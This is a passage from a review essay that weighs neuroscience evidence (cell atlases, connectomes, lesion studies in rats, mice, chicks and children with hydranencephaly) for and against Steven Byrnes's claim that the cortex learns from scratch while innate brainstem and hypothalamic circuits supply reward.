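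If these critics are right, the cortex should contain useful content that neither the outside world nor the fetal brain's own activity could have taught it, and some inborn abilities should disappear when an animal loses its cortex early. Damage in adults is weaker evidence. People who lose a certain face-responsive area of the cortex have lasting trouble with faces, but this shows only where the skill ends up, because an area that had learned about faces from scratch might be just as hard to replace.

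### When does a brain start?

Some developmental psychologists think that even Spelke's question is badly posed. In *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that by treating core knowledge as a product of evolution, she leaves out how it develops. As Spelke describes their position, researchers should treat any stimulation as potentially crucial until it is ruled out. She replies that no experiment could meet this standard, since an animal cannot live without the stimulation of its own heartbeat.

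The neuroscientist who commented under Byrnes's post raised a similar objection to the comparison with a randomly initialised network. An engineer sets the starting weights before training begins, but it is unclear when a brain counts as "initialised". The commenter suggested that it could be when the first synapses form, when the brain has pruned its surplus connections, or at birth. Neurons become active while the brain is still wiring itself. Their activity strengthens some connections, removes others and adds new ones, and this changes the activity that follows. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) likewise treats the wiring as a continuous series in which each stage modifies the one before.

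Byrnes replied with a test that doesn't need a starting moment. He asked whether future code that performs the same useful computations as the cortex, for the same reasons, might look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm. The commenter found this conceivable and largely accepted the argument, but still expected the real cortex to contain quirks from its evolution that the code would lack.

However, the word "might" makes the test easy to pass. Passing it can show that an AGI could learn from scratch, which is weaker than the claim that the cortex does. A programmer who followed the brain closely might also copy any head start that evolution provided.

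The commenter also thought that a brain would need strong prior assumptions to learn so much so quickly. Byrnes agreed, but denied that these assumptions have to be in the starting weights. His example was the convolutional network, a design for recognising images. Each unit receives input from only a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same weights to every patch, so it learns local patterns easily and can recognise them wherever they appear. Its weights can still start out random, in which case its first answers are useless.

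The commenter then found a loophole in the definition. If the genome can specify any learning rule, the rule's first step could set every weight to its adult value. Such a brain would count as learning from scratch even though it had learned nothing from its data. To close the loophole, the definition has to require that useful content depend on the data. An experimenter can check this by changing the activity that reaches a circuit. If the circuit ends up the same whatever it receives, development built it, and if its content changes with the activity, it has learned. Many circuits could fall in between, as these critics would predict.

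Artificial networks show that a verdict can depend on the definition of learning from scratch. In *Structure as Computation*, Zhou (2026) simulated the growth of a circuit of 85 neurons from a single cell, using rules derived from mouse gene data. The circuit initially recognised digits no better than chance, but usually reached about 90% accuracy after one pass through the training examples. It would count as learning from scratch and the rebuilt network of Shuvaev and colleagues would not, even though Zhou also credits inherited structure for the circuit's success.

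Inherited content can also be hidden. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) used a small network, standing in for the genome, to generate the links between the modules of a larger network that performs memory tasks. The larger network also has to learn the output connections that read off the answer. Without them, its answers would be noise even if the links between modules were already right for the task. Byrnes's definition depends on whether outputs are useful at first, so it would miss this inherited content. A better test would measure how much learning the output connections still needed.

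*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown by developmental rules had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones, and that learning then adapted them further. The comparison included only 65 competent random networks. The two groups also differed in connection strength, so the advantage may not come from the wiring alone.

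### Reward without a separate source

The remaining objection concerns the reward function R. Luiz Pessoa, a neuroscientist at the University of Maryland, argues that emotion and motivation arise from networks that span the cortex and subcortex. Applied to reward, his view suggests that these regions together determine what counts as rewarding, and that no part of the brain contains a fixed R.

On this view, an animal that loses its cortex early should differ from an intact one in what it finds rewarding, even for basics such as food and warmth, as well as in its knowledge of how to get them. Damage to the same cells in the hypothalamus should also change a drive differently depending on which parts of the cortex are intact.

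Recordings should show no group of subcortical cells that computes reward by a rule that stays the same while the cortex learns. Briefly silencing the cortex should change the subcortical response to a taste, even when the taste and the animal's hunger stay the same.

Byrnes also expects some of this in adults, because their learned predictions feed into reward. If p stands for those predictions, the formula becomes r = R(b, s, p), and silencing the cortex changes p. The two views differ more clearly about an animal too young to have learned any predictions. Byrnes expects its reward response to survive without the cortex, while under the rival view it should change.

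### Where the predictions differ

The table sets out what each side should expect. A dash means that the view makes no distinctive prediction.

| Evidence | Supporters | Critics who expect innate content | Critics who see no sharp starting point | Critics who deny a separate reward source | Can it separate the views? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring of the cortex | Orderly on a large scale, with fine connections that are useless before learning | Fine connections that already suit a task | Fine connections that form and change with activity throughout development | — | Yes, if researchers can see the fine wiring early enough |
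| Early loss of the cortex | Inborn reactions and basic drives survive | Some inborn abilities disappear | The effect depends on the age at which the damage occurs | The drives themselves change | Yes |
| Newborn behaviour on its own | Useful behaviour soon after birth | The same | The same | The same | **No: same prediction** |
| Recordings from the cortex before outside experience | No useful content beyond what the fetus could have learned | Useful content that remains when internal training activity is absent or altered | Content that depends on activity to varying degrees | — | Yes, if researchers also control internal activity |
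| Recordings of reward signals | A fixed innate rule, with some learned inputs | A fixed rule, perhaps with direct links from innate concepts | — | No subcortical rule that stays fixed as the cortex learns | Yes, but mainly in very young animals |
| Artificial agents | A fixed reward can train an agent that starts with random weights | The same, though a useful start would help | The same | The same, because engineers can choose to build a separate reward | **No: same prediction** |

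## What connectomes and cell atlases show about innate wiring

If Byrnes is right, connections between individual neurons in a young brain's learning subsystem (the cortex, striatum and cerebellum) should be useless until learning changes them, while the genome should specify the circuits of the other subsystem (the hypothalamus and brainstem) in detail. Cell atlases, which catalogue a brain's cell types and their locations, and connectomes, which record which neurons connect to which, both provide evidence about this. Biologists have had atlases of the whole mouse brain since 2023, but they have complete connectomes only for much smaller brains, such as those of a roundworm and a fruit fly.

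### How biologists make a cell atlas

Nearly all the cells of a mouse carry the same genes, but different types of cell use different ones. An active gene produces RNA, so a cell's RNA shows which genes it is using. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, dissected the brains of 317 mice and read the RNA of about 7 million single cells. After they discarded damaged cells and debris, about 4 million remained. Software sorted these by gene activity into smaller and smaller groups, ending with 5,322 clusters, 98% of them neuronal.

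Reading RNA this way breaks up the tissue, so each cell's exact position is lost. The team therefore took 59 thin slices of another mouse's brain, measured 500 informative genes in place, and matched every cell to the most similar cluster.

Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, sampled cell nuclei instead of whole cells from 92 places in the brains of 55 mice and got usable readings from 4,388,420 nuclei. They sorted these into 4,998 clusters, splitting each group until they could no longer find at least three marker genes to separate its parts. Diversity was highest in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which together with the midbrain make up the brainstem.

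### Many copies or many types

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, compared the number of cell types in each region of the mouse brain with its number of neurons. Both had worked on the atlas of Langlieb and colleagues. They describe the relationship as a power law,

T = cNᵏ

where T is the number of types, N is the number of neurons and c is a constant. If k is below 1, types increase more slowly than neurons, and Chen and Macosko put the cortex, striatum and cerebellum in this category. They put the hypothalamus, pallidum and brainstem in the other, where k is above 1 and types increase faster than neurons. Their text gives no value for either exponent. As an invented example, if k were 0.2, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have about 2.5 times as many types. If k were 1.2, it would have about 250 times as many.

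Chen and Macosko attribute the difference to what the two subsystems do. A learning system can store more if it has more copies of the same unit, much as engineers can enlarge an artificial network without redesigning it. An innate reaction needs its own circuitry, and the brainstem runs hundreds of such reactions. For swallowing, for example, a circuit in the medulla has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order while monitoring the animal's breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway.

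Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be the more diverse part of the brain. Richard Masland, who had studied the retina's many cell types, estimated that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 cell types.

Byrnes argues that the genome can wire together only places it can pick out in advance. The atlases also bear on this argument, because a cell type in a known region is such a place. Langlieb and colleagues could identify 93% of their clusters by a small combination of genes, typically three. Of the clusters they could place on the map, 60% lay in three or fewer fine anatomical structures. The hypothalamus and brainstem thus contain many small groups of cells that the genome could wire individually, whereas in the cortex very large numbers of neurons share a type.

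### Other explanations of the count

Chen and Macosko took the division into learning and steering subsystems from Byrnes. They thank him for the idea and for help with the writing, and thank Marblestone for conversations, so their paper is not independent support for the framework. The pattern in the data has more independent support, since Yao and colleagues also found the most clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, although they had sampled far more cells from the cortex. They may even have undercounted types in the midbrain and hindbrain, where large neurons often don't survive the preparation.

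Chen and Macosko call the cell types of the hypothalamus and brainstem highly discrete, but Yao and colleagues found that clusters there resemble one another more closely than clusters in the cortex do. They also found more clusters in a single cortical area than in many of the small nuclei of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Because cortical types are widespread and intermixed, the cortex looks simpler in comparisons of whole regions than in comparisons of small pieces. Yao and colleagues also caution that some clusters may not be true cell types.

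They also suggest that evolutionary history is a cause. The lower part of the brain handles survival, and they think it is older and that evolution has preserved many dedicated cell types there. The upper part handles adaptation to the environment and has changed faster. Chen and Macosko, like Byrnes, reject age as the dividing line. Even so, the evolutionary explanation would account for much of the pattern without implying anything about what a newborn's cortex can do.

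Some of the scaling is simple arithmetic. Combining two cortical areas that share all their types doubles the number of neurons but adds no types, whereas combining two brainstem nuclei that share none doubles both. In a region made of separate innate circuits, the number of types should therefore grow in proportion to the number of neurons, giving a k of 1. For k to exceed 1, larger regions would also need fewer neurons per type, which Chen and Macosko's account doesn't obviously predict. Their argument depends more on the gap between the two exponents than on whether the higher one exceeds 1.

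A more basic problem is that the number of cell types doesn't measure how much a region learns. The retina has dozens of cell types in precise, repeated circuits, and the genome specifies much of their wiring. A larger retina could have more copies of those circuits without any new cell types, so a region can grow this way without being a learning system.

A small number of cell types would not rule out innate content either. The Allen Institute's *Study maps all the types of neurons across two major structures* (2021) reported gradients of cell types across the mouse cortex and hippocampus. A neuron's position on a gradient could serve as an address that a count of separate types would miss. Shuvaev and colleagues' artificial "genome" used labels on individual neurons, and gradients might supply similar but cruder labels.

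The atlases are therefore weak evidence about learning from scratch. The idea of innate modules would have gained support if each cortical area had turned out to have its own set of cell types, so the actual result counts slightly against it. Byrnes's claim is compatible with either result, because he allows for very different learning algorithms in different patches of cortex. The atlases give more support to his account of the steering subsystem, especially alongside experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents caused thirst, itch or nausea.

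We do not know whether the same scaling holds in primates. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* covers 18 regions of a small monkey's brain, but only small parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

### Why random wiring would force learning

Byrnes has a more direct argument based on pattern separation, the mixing of incoming signals by many small cells. Suppose an animal has 50 channels for smell, and two odours each activate 25 of them, with 20 (80%) in common. A circuit that learns something about one odour will tend to apply it to the other.

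Now add a layer of 2,000 cells. Each receives 7 channels chosen at random and fires only if all 7 are active. If C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n, the chance that a given cell fires for the first odour is

C(25, 7) ÷ C(50, 7) = 480,700 ÷ 99,884,400 ≈ 0.005

so about 10 of the 2,000 cells fire. The share of these that also fire for the second odour is

C(20, 7) ÷ C(25, 7) = 77,520 ÷ 480,700 ≈ 0.16

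The overlap has fallen from 80% to 16%, so the animal can learn about one odour with little effect on its response to the other. Learning changes only the connections leading out of the mixing layer, so the brain avoids the difficult job of passing errors back through several layers.

But a different ten cells fire in each animal, so Byrnes thinks any neuron further along has to learn what its inputs mean. However, he says in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* that he isn't sure whether the wiring is random in vertebrates, and his experimental evidence comes from the fruit fly.

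### The fly's mushroom body

The mushroom body is the fly's main centre for learned associations. On each side of the brain it has about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells. About 150 projection neurons bring them smell signals in some 50 separate channels, and each Kenyon cell takes input from six to eight projection neurons on average. The Kenyon cells pass their signals to 34 output neurons.

In 2013, Sophie Caron and colleagues traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells and found that each cell combined a different and apparently random set of odour channels. Neither the odours the channels carry nor the cells' anatomy or developmental origin explained the combinations, according to the review *Shedding Light on Inter-Individual Variability of Olfactory Circuits in Drosophila*. *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection* reports that the wiring also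 differs from one fly to another.

Lack of space in the genome cannot explain why the fly's wiring seems random. Listing 7 of 50 channels for each of 2,000 cells would take 2,000 × 7 × log₂ 50, or about 79,000 bits. That is roughly 10 kilobytes, and the fly's genome has well over 100 million letters. Byrnes's point about genome size may still apply to the human cerebellum, but the fly evidence favours his other explanation, that random mixing works well, though random wiring may simply be easier to grow.

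The same projection neurons also run to the lateral horn, which researchers think underlies innate responses to smells. The neurons there combine particular channels in the same way in every fly. *A structured representation of odors in the fly mushroom body* explicitly contrasts this fixed wiring with the variable wiring of the learning centre. Byrnes would expect this difference, though the evidence here comes from only one kind of animal.

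Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, later traced the connections in electron microscope images of a whole fly brain. They found, however, that projection neurons that respond mostly to food odours converge on the same Kenyon cells more often than chance would predict. The branches of these neurons lie close together, so a Kenyon cell that reaches into the area tends to connect to several of them. In a simulation, the real wiring distinguished odours less well than random wiring, except when the signals came through the food channels.

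Byrnes could call this an innate bias in what the fly learns easily, which his definition allows. But the extra convergence is strongest on certain classes of Kenyon cell, and the genome can specify different wiring for each class. An output neuron that received input mainly from one of these classes could get a rough signal for "probably food" before the fly had learned anything.

Kenyon cells that receive visual signals also sample their inputs at random, but from a restricted set. *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* counts 469 neurons that supply them, directly or indirectly, out of 7,851 that could, and the selection seems to be much the same in each brain. Development appears to determine which visual signals the fly can learn about through these cells, but leaves the combinations to chance.

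Random mixing also preserves more information than Byrnes's argument suggests. In the earlier example, an odour that activates 30 channels instead of 25 would make about 41 cells fire instead of 10. The particular cells would differ between flies, but an output neuron that added up input from all 2,000 Kenyon cells would receive about four times as much in almost every fly. Real output neurons respond alike in different flies because they pool input from many Kenyon cells, which requires no learning.

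However, the total number of firing cells cannot separate two odours that each activate 25 channels, because both make about ten cells fire. To treat one odour as good and the other as bad, the fly has to learn which cells matter, with the help of dopamine neurons that signal reward and punishment. With random wiring, an animal therefore has to learn the value of a specific odour, but not of every property of odours. If the cortex has similar layers, the argument would apply much better to a specific concept such as "grandmother's cake" than to a general property such as "something bright".

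### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

The MICrONS project, a consortium of US laboratories, published a map of part of the mouse visual cortex in 2025. The map covers about a cubic millimetre and contains more than 500 million synapses, the points where neurons connect. The researchers had also recorded the activity of more than 70,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what a neuron responds to with which neurons it connects to.

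Neurons with similar responses connected to one another more often than expected from how close their branches were, both within a visual area and between areas. Many inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, also connected preferentially to particular types of target.

The second finding fits any of the rival views, because everyone agrees that the genome can encode wiring rules for cell types. Learning could produce the first finding, even though it sounds more like innate design. If neurons that are active together strengthen their connections, those with similar responses will end up linked. The consortium also trained artificial networks on a simple classification task, and the networks developed the same tendency. This shows that learning can create the pattern, but not that it did so in the mouse.

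No map of an adult cortex shows what the starting wiring was. In 2023 Byrnes compared such maps to the final settings of a trained network, which reveal the training method only indirectly. For example, Shuvaev's rebuilt digit network and an ordinary trained one would both contain useful connections, although the first inherited them and the second learned them.

### Comparing ages, individuals and deprived animals

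Maps of younger brains would show how much order exists before most learning. Researchers have already made such maps for the roundworm. The first worm connectome took a decade, but a later team completed eight in two years (Jain and Lichtman, 2026, *From Pixels to Minds*). Those eight came from genetically identical worms at ages from hatching to adulthood. The brain's overall layout stayed the same as the worms grew, but many connections changed, and each worm's wiring was partly unique.

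The worm's genome is large enough to list every connection, yet individual worms still differ in their wiring. Because accidents of growth can also cause such differences, a difference between two animals is poor evidence of learning from scratch. Similarity is more informative, because if siblings with different experiences have the same fine connections in the cortex, beyond what cell type and position explain, the genome or something they shared before birth must be responsible.

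Deprivation experiments could help separate those two causes. Researchers could block or alter the activity that reaches the cortex in some animals, including the spontaneous waves from the retina before the eyes open, and compare them with normal animals. Connections that appear in both groups do not depend on that activity. Some circuits may even form without any neural activity.

Mapping a brain with an electron microscope destroys it, so these comparisons need different animals at each age. Even a study with three ages, two conditions and three animals per group would require 18 maps. Small blocks of tissue would be enough for the cortex, but a complete innate circuit may run through much of the brain.

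### Maps of the steering circuits

The hypothalamus and brainstem matter most for the claim about innate reward, and their wiring is much less well known than their cell types. The atlas *HypoMap* describes the gene activity of 384,925 cells from the mouse hypothalamus, but not their connections. In early 2026, Jain and Lichtman wrote that many laboratories were still trying to work out how to map a whole mouse brain. The MICrONS map covers about 0.2% of a mouse brain, which has a volume of roughly 500 cubic millimetres.

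Marblestone and Payne write in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that neuroscientists have not mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal. The best existing maps cover the cortex and leave out the deep structures that compute reward.

Byrnes argued in 2023 for mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem first. He expects more maps of the cortex to add little to what neuroscientists know about how it learns. He thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem consist of hundreds of peculiar circuits that each do a particular job, so researchers could learn a good deal from the wiring itself. Researchers tend to study such a circuit only if it matters for a well-known disease, as the hunger circuits do for obesity. He most wants human maps, because people's social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees.

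Marblestone and Payne propose that the US government spend $150 million over five years to map five brains. Two would come from a male and a female laboratory mouse, and the others from a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a tree shrew (which is territorial) and a naked mole-rat (which lives in highly cooperative colonies). They expect new microscopes and molecular labels to cut the cost of a mouse connectome from a projected billion dollars to about $30 million. Both have a stake in the plan, because Payne runs E11 Bio, which develops such methods, and Marblestone co-founded the organisation behind E11 Bio.

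Comparing voles with mice suits a search for innate drives. If evolution gave the two species different social rewards, their hypothalamus and brainstem should differ in ways that help explain why only the voles form pairs. The proposal could show how steering circuits differ between species. But it includes no newborn or deprived animals, so it would do little to establish whether the cortex starts with useful content.

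Even a complete map would need a lot of interpretation. Jain and Lichtman point out that a wiring diagram leaves out the chemical signals that can change how a whole circuit works, and the hypothalamus relies heavily on these signals. Biologists have had the worm's connectome for about forty years and still can't fully explain its behaviour.

### The map that would settle the dispute

A decisive study would map both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus in each mouse. It would use different mice for three stages of development, which are when cortical neurons first connect, just before the eyes open at about two weeks, and adulthood. Half the mice would grow up with altered retinal activity. Each map would need cell-type labels and, where possible, recordings from the same neurons, so that researchers could test whether a circuit does anything useful as well as whether it looks orderly.

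The colliculus would provide a check on the method, because Byrnes and his critics can agree that it contains an innate circuit for detecting an approaching predator. If maps made before the eyes open didn't show that circuit, their failure to show innate content in the cortex wouldn't be evidence that the cortex has none.

Byrnes should expect the earliest cortical connections to depend on cell type, layer and rough position, and otherwise to look random. He should also expect any finer order that appears before the eyes open to change when retinal activity is altered, but the colliculus to develop much the same predator detector in every animal. Spelke or Pinker should expect some cortical circuits to be ready for a task, such as tracking an object, and to remain ready in the mice with altered activity. Critics who see no sharp starting point would predict that altered activity changes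 some early cortical connections and spares others, and that the wiring is not purely random at any age.

The strongest evidence against Byrnes's view would be a group of cortical neurons that already responded to something like a face or another mouse, and that had the same direct connection to a particular innate reaction in every newborn, regardless of what activity had reached the cortex. The genome would then have attached at least one value to a concept without a Thought Assessor, which Byrnes says it cannot do.

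## What animals and infants do without a working cortex

A wiring map can show that a connection exists, but not whether an animal depends on it. To find that out, researchers destroy or silence part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes says the steering subsystem would have to be responsible for any useful behaviour an infant has not learned. If he is right, such behaviour should survive the loss of the whole learning subsystem.

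Most of the relevant experiments remove only the cortex and leave the striatum and cerebellum, which Byrnes also places in the learning subsystem. A behaviour that survives doesn't need the cortex, but the steering subsystem may not produce it alone.

### Rats without a cortex

Most of the work on decorticate rats (rats without a cortex) was done between the 1960s and the 1980s. Ian Whishaw reviewed it in 1990, and *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) draws on that review. Once they have recovered from surgery, decorticate rats in an ordinary cage look normal to a casual observer. They stand, climb, groom, swim, eat and defend themselves. Both sexes can mate, although parts of the normal sequence are missing. Females that lost their cortex as newborns are poorer mothers than intact rats, but they raise their pups to maturity.

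In *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*, Byrnes recalls that rats without a cortex can swim to a platform they can see and climb onto it, but fail if the platform is just below the surface and they have to work out its position from distant landmarks. According to McGill University, intact rats swim straight to a hidden platform after the first few tries, even in opaque water.

This failure fits Byrnes's view that the cortex stores a learned model of the surroundings, but it does little to decide between him and his critics, who also accept that a rat has to learn where a particular platform is. The loss of an unlearned behaviour would be more informative. *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?*, an online essay that summarises Whishaw's review, gives two possible examples. Decorticate rats don't hoard food. They also quickly learn to avoid an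 object that shocks them, but they don't bury it in sawdust as intact rats do.

Hoarding and burying look like instincts, so a critic could argue from their loss that the cortex supplies them. Whishaw suggests that the rats may fail to bury the object because they have trouble with the movements. Hoarding might depend on remembering where the store is. Neither loss is strong evidence against Byrnes unless intact rats show the behaviour before they have learned the skills it requires.

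### The urge to play

Young rats play-fight, and a bout often ends with one rat pinning another on its back. To test whether rats have to learn to want to play-fight, Ikemoto and Panksepp, in *The effects of early social isolation on the motivation for social play*, housed some alone from the age of 15 days. When these rats later met others reared the same way, they played at least as often as rats with normal company. They had spent their first two weeks with their families but had had little chance to learn play-fighting.

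In *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994) removed the cortex from newborn rats and watched them play as juveniles. When both rats in a pair lacked a cortex, they pinned each other about half as often as intact pairs did. But they invited play as often as intact rats, and they played just as vigorously, as measured by an activity platform. When a rat without a cortex played with an intact one, the difference in pins disappeared.

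Pellis, Pellis and Whishaw (1992), in *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats*, explain why decorticate rats pin each other about half as often as intact rats. Their decorticate rats attacked as often as intact ones and were just as likely to defend themselves, but they used an adult style of defence that is less likely to leave a rat on its back. Counting only pins therefore underestimates their interest in play.

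The same caution applies to lesions below the cortex. In a study of 54 young rats, *Dorsomedial diencephalic involvement in the juvenile play of rats*, Siviy and Panksepp damaged one of two areas of the thalamus. Pins fell by 33% after damage to one area and 73% after damage to the other. The larger drop may reflect a weaker urge to play, but changes in touch, movement or style of defence could also reduce pins.

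Pellis, Pellis and Bell (2010) conclude in their review, *The Function of Play in the Development of the Social Brain*, that circuits below the cortex motivate play, while the cortex adjusts it to age and situation. Playing then changes other parts of the cortex and improves the rat's social skills. This is close to Byrnes's general picture, in which innate circuits push a young animal towards experiences that its learning subsystem can use.

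The juvenile style of defence is a complication because it depends on the cortex. A 25-day-old rat may have learned it, or the cortex may have an inborn tendency to restrain the adult style. If intact rats reared alone from a much earlier age also defended themselves like juveniles, learning would be a less likely explanation.

### Losing the cortex early or suddenly

The effect of losing the cortex on mouse calls depends on how the animal loses it. Hammerschmidt, Whelan and colleagues (2015), in *Mice lacking the cerebral cortex develop normal song*, studied mice with a genetic defect that left them missing the hippocampus and most of the cortex. They recorded 15 of these mice and 13 normal littermates at nine days old, during four minutes away from the nest. The two groups' calls didn't differ significantly in number or sound. Mice begin to hear at about 10 to 12 days, so the pups could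 not have learned the calls by listening.

The team also recorded 14 adult males without most of their cortex and 9 normal ones as they courted females. The only significant difference was in how often they used two types of short call. With so few animals, the experiment could have missed small effects. Hammerschmidt and colleagues attribute the surviving calls to the striatum as well as the midbrain, so this isn't clear evidence that the steering subsystem alone can produce them.

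*Cortical circuits modulate mouse social vocalizations* (Gan-Or and London, 2023) seems at first to contradict them. Silencing a small area at the front of the cortex made mice that had grown up normally call less, and stimulating the same area made mice call.

Both results can be true. A mouse that never had this area may develop other ways of triggering its calls, which can hide what the area normally does. Suddenly silencing the area in a mouse that has always had it may remove a signal that the rest of the brain depends on, which can make the area look more essential than it is. The mice without most of their cortex matter more for Byrnes's prediction, because they show that a mouse can develop normal calls without most of its cortex.

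### Children born with almost no cortex

In hydranencephaly, a fetus loses most of its cortex, often because of a stroke, and fluid fills the space. Some of these children live for decades. The neurologist Alan Shewmon and colleagues examined four such children in familiar surroundings and, in a 1999 report, judged all four to be conscious. Scientific American's *Does self awareness require a complex brain* describes children who smiled, laughed, cried, could tell familiar people from strangers and preferred some kinds of music.

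Merker joined an internet group for families of such children and in 2004 spent a week with five of the families, whose children were between ten months and five years old. He describes the children smiling and laughing in play with familiar adults, and arching their backs and crying at things they disliked. A few kicked hanging toys to make a noise or worked switches that turned toys on.

Merker was mainly interested in consciousness, but his account also bears on innate reward, because children with very little cortex still seem to find some things pleasant and others unpleasant. However, *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* objects that he did not analyse images of the children's brains or test their responses quantitatively.

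For *Consciousness without cortex*, Aleman and Merker (2014) later surveyed 108 caregivers, mostly through the same kind of support group. Of those who answered each question, 89% said their child smiled and 91% said the child recognised close family, but only 26% said the child reached for objects. The respondents were volunteers, and 29 of the children had already died. Aleman and Merker also mention a woman with hydranencephaly in an institution who seemed unresponsive. They suspect poor care can explain such cases, but families whose children respond may also be more likely to join a group and fill in a long questionnaire.

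Another difficulty is that most of these children keep some cortex. Merker argues that these remnants don't explain the children's abilities, because the children usually hear better than they see, even though part of the visual cortex often survives and the auditory cortex rarely does. In the survey, 93% of caregivers said their child could hear and 31% said their child could see. This pattern arises because the children's optic nerves are damaged, while the hearing system in their brainstem is intact.

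That argument is stronger for hearing than for emotion, because some children keep tissue along the midline, including part of the frontal cortex, which could contribute to their laughter and distress. The neurologist Eduard Gamper published a case without this problem in 1926. He filmed a girl smiling, and an examination after her death found no neural tissue above the thalamus, which had not worked. She would have had no striatum either, so her smile is better evidence for the steering subsystem than anything in the survey, although it comes from one child.

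The children must have learned their preferences for particular voices and tunes. The learning could have happened in surviving parts of the striatum or cortex, as Byrnes would expect. But if a child with a brain like that of Gamper's patient came to love a particular tune, Byrnes would have to explain how the brainstem or cerebellum had learned its value.

### Three questions about a newborn

Newborns provide a test without surgery, but Byrnes lists three questions that researchers have to answer about any such result: whether the behaviour is real, whether the infant has learned it, and which part of the brain drives it.

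The best-known dispute over the first of these is about whether newborns are imitating when they stick out their tongues at an adult who has just done the same. Some psychologists think they are, and Byrnes says that two respected books on child development treat this as established. Other researchers think newborns stick out their tongues at anything interesting, as part of exploring with the mouth, and flashing lights and bursts of music produce the same response. If they are right, the newborn isn't copying the adult, and neither side has to explain an inborn ability to imitate.

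Newborn chicks provide a better test of learning. Justin Wood at Indiana University, Spelke and other colleagues hatched chicks in darkness and raised them in rooms with video screens to control what they saw. The chicks became attached to a virtual object. In the easier version of the first test, the object moved behind one of two virtual screens, and all eight chicks spent more time near the correct one. The chance of this would have been 1 in 256 if each chick had been equally likely to favour either screen.

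The team then raised eight more chicks. Four saw thousands of events in which a hidden object reappeared where it should, and the other four saw it reappear behind the wrong screen. In the test, all eight still went to the screen the object had moved behind, and the two groups didn't differ. The chicks had evidently not learned this from what they saw after hatching. But spontaneous activity in the retina could have trained their brains inside the egg, or they could have a learning system with a very strong bias.

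Byrnes suspects that an innate circuit in the chick's equivalent of the superior colliculus keeps track of where something worth approaching was last seen. He calls this speculative. The experiment cannot show whether he is right, because nobody removed or silenced any part of the chicks' brains.

Human newborns will follow a simple pattern arranged like a face further than a scrambled one. In 1991, John Morton and Mark Johnson attributed this to a mechanism below the cortex that keeps faces in view so that the cortex can learn about them. Byrnes also cites a 2023 paper by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. In their view, developmental psychologists have often credited the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces.

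Hydranencephaly gives this some independent support. Merker notes that affected newborns may have no obvious symptoms, and that doctors sometimes discover the condition only when the infant misses later milestones. But a routine examination could easily miss subtle differences in what a newborn looks at. Although the cortex gains control of movement late, it could contain useful information before then, which is why researchers also record activity and selectivity inside the young cortex.

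### Removing a drive

If the steering subsystem contains separate innate drives, damage to small groups of its cells should remove one drive and spare others. Parenting in mice is one example. In 2014, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified a group of cells in the hypothalamus that produce galanin, a signalling molecule. Virgin male mice normally attack pups, but when the researchers activated these cells, the males groomed the pups instead. Killing the cells severely impaired parental behaviour in both sexes.

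Scientific American's *A Command Center in the Mammalian Brain Orchestrates Parenting Behaviors* reports that Dulac's team later traced where the cells send their signals. One branch affected grooming but not whether parents retrieved their pups. When the researchers stimulated another branch, which runs to a midbrain area involved in reward, mice worked harder to get past barriers to their pups. So about 6,000 cells, in a brain of some 100 million neurons, coordinate several parts of parenting.

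This is good evidence for an innate drive where Byrnes expects one, but it doesn't show that the galanin cells compute the reward of parenting. They receive signals from all over the brain, so they might relay a result computed by other cells. Telling these possibilities apart also requires recordings from the galanin cells.

### Why being necessary isn't the same as doing the job

A lesion shows that a behaviour needs something in the damaged area, but not what that area contributes. In 1951, Bal Anand and John Brobeck reported that rats stopped eating after damage to the side of the hypothalamus, and researchers came to regard the area as a feeding centre. Later work showed that much of the effect came from cutting dopamine fibres that merely pass through the area. Methods that target one type of cell, as Dulac's do, largely avoid this mistake.

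Damage can also upset the balance between healthy areas. An animal that loses the visual cortex on one side has trouble seeing things on the opposite side, but then damaging the superior colliculus in the other half of the brain can partly restore its responses to them (the Sprague effect). A second injury can hardly put back lost information, so some of the original deficit must have come from the imbalance.

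The timing of a loss can reveal more about what a brain area does. In the earlier example, a child had learned to give cake a value of 0.875. If a lesion destroyed that learned value but spared the innate reward, the child would stop seeking cake immediately, although a taste would still yield a reward of 1. If the lesion instead removed the innate reward, the child would seek cake at first, but each unrewarding taste would halve the learned value, to about 0.44 and then 0.22. An experimenter who tested the child only after many such tastes would find little interest in cake in either case, and could not tell whether the lesion had removed the learned value or the innate reward.

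### Early damage and moral behaviour

Some human brain lesions affect social and moral values, which are far more complicated than the value of a food. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults who had suffered damage to the front of the cortex before the age of 16 months. Both had normal basic intellectual abilities but behaved very badly towards other people, ignored the future consequences of their decisions and didn't improve when others tried to correct them. They also couldn't reason about social and moral rules. People who suffer similar damage as adults usually can, although they behave badly too.

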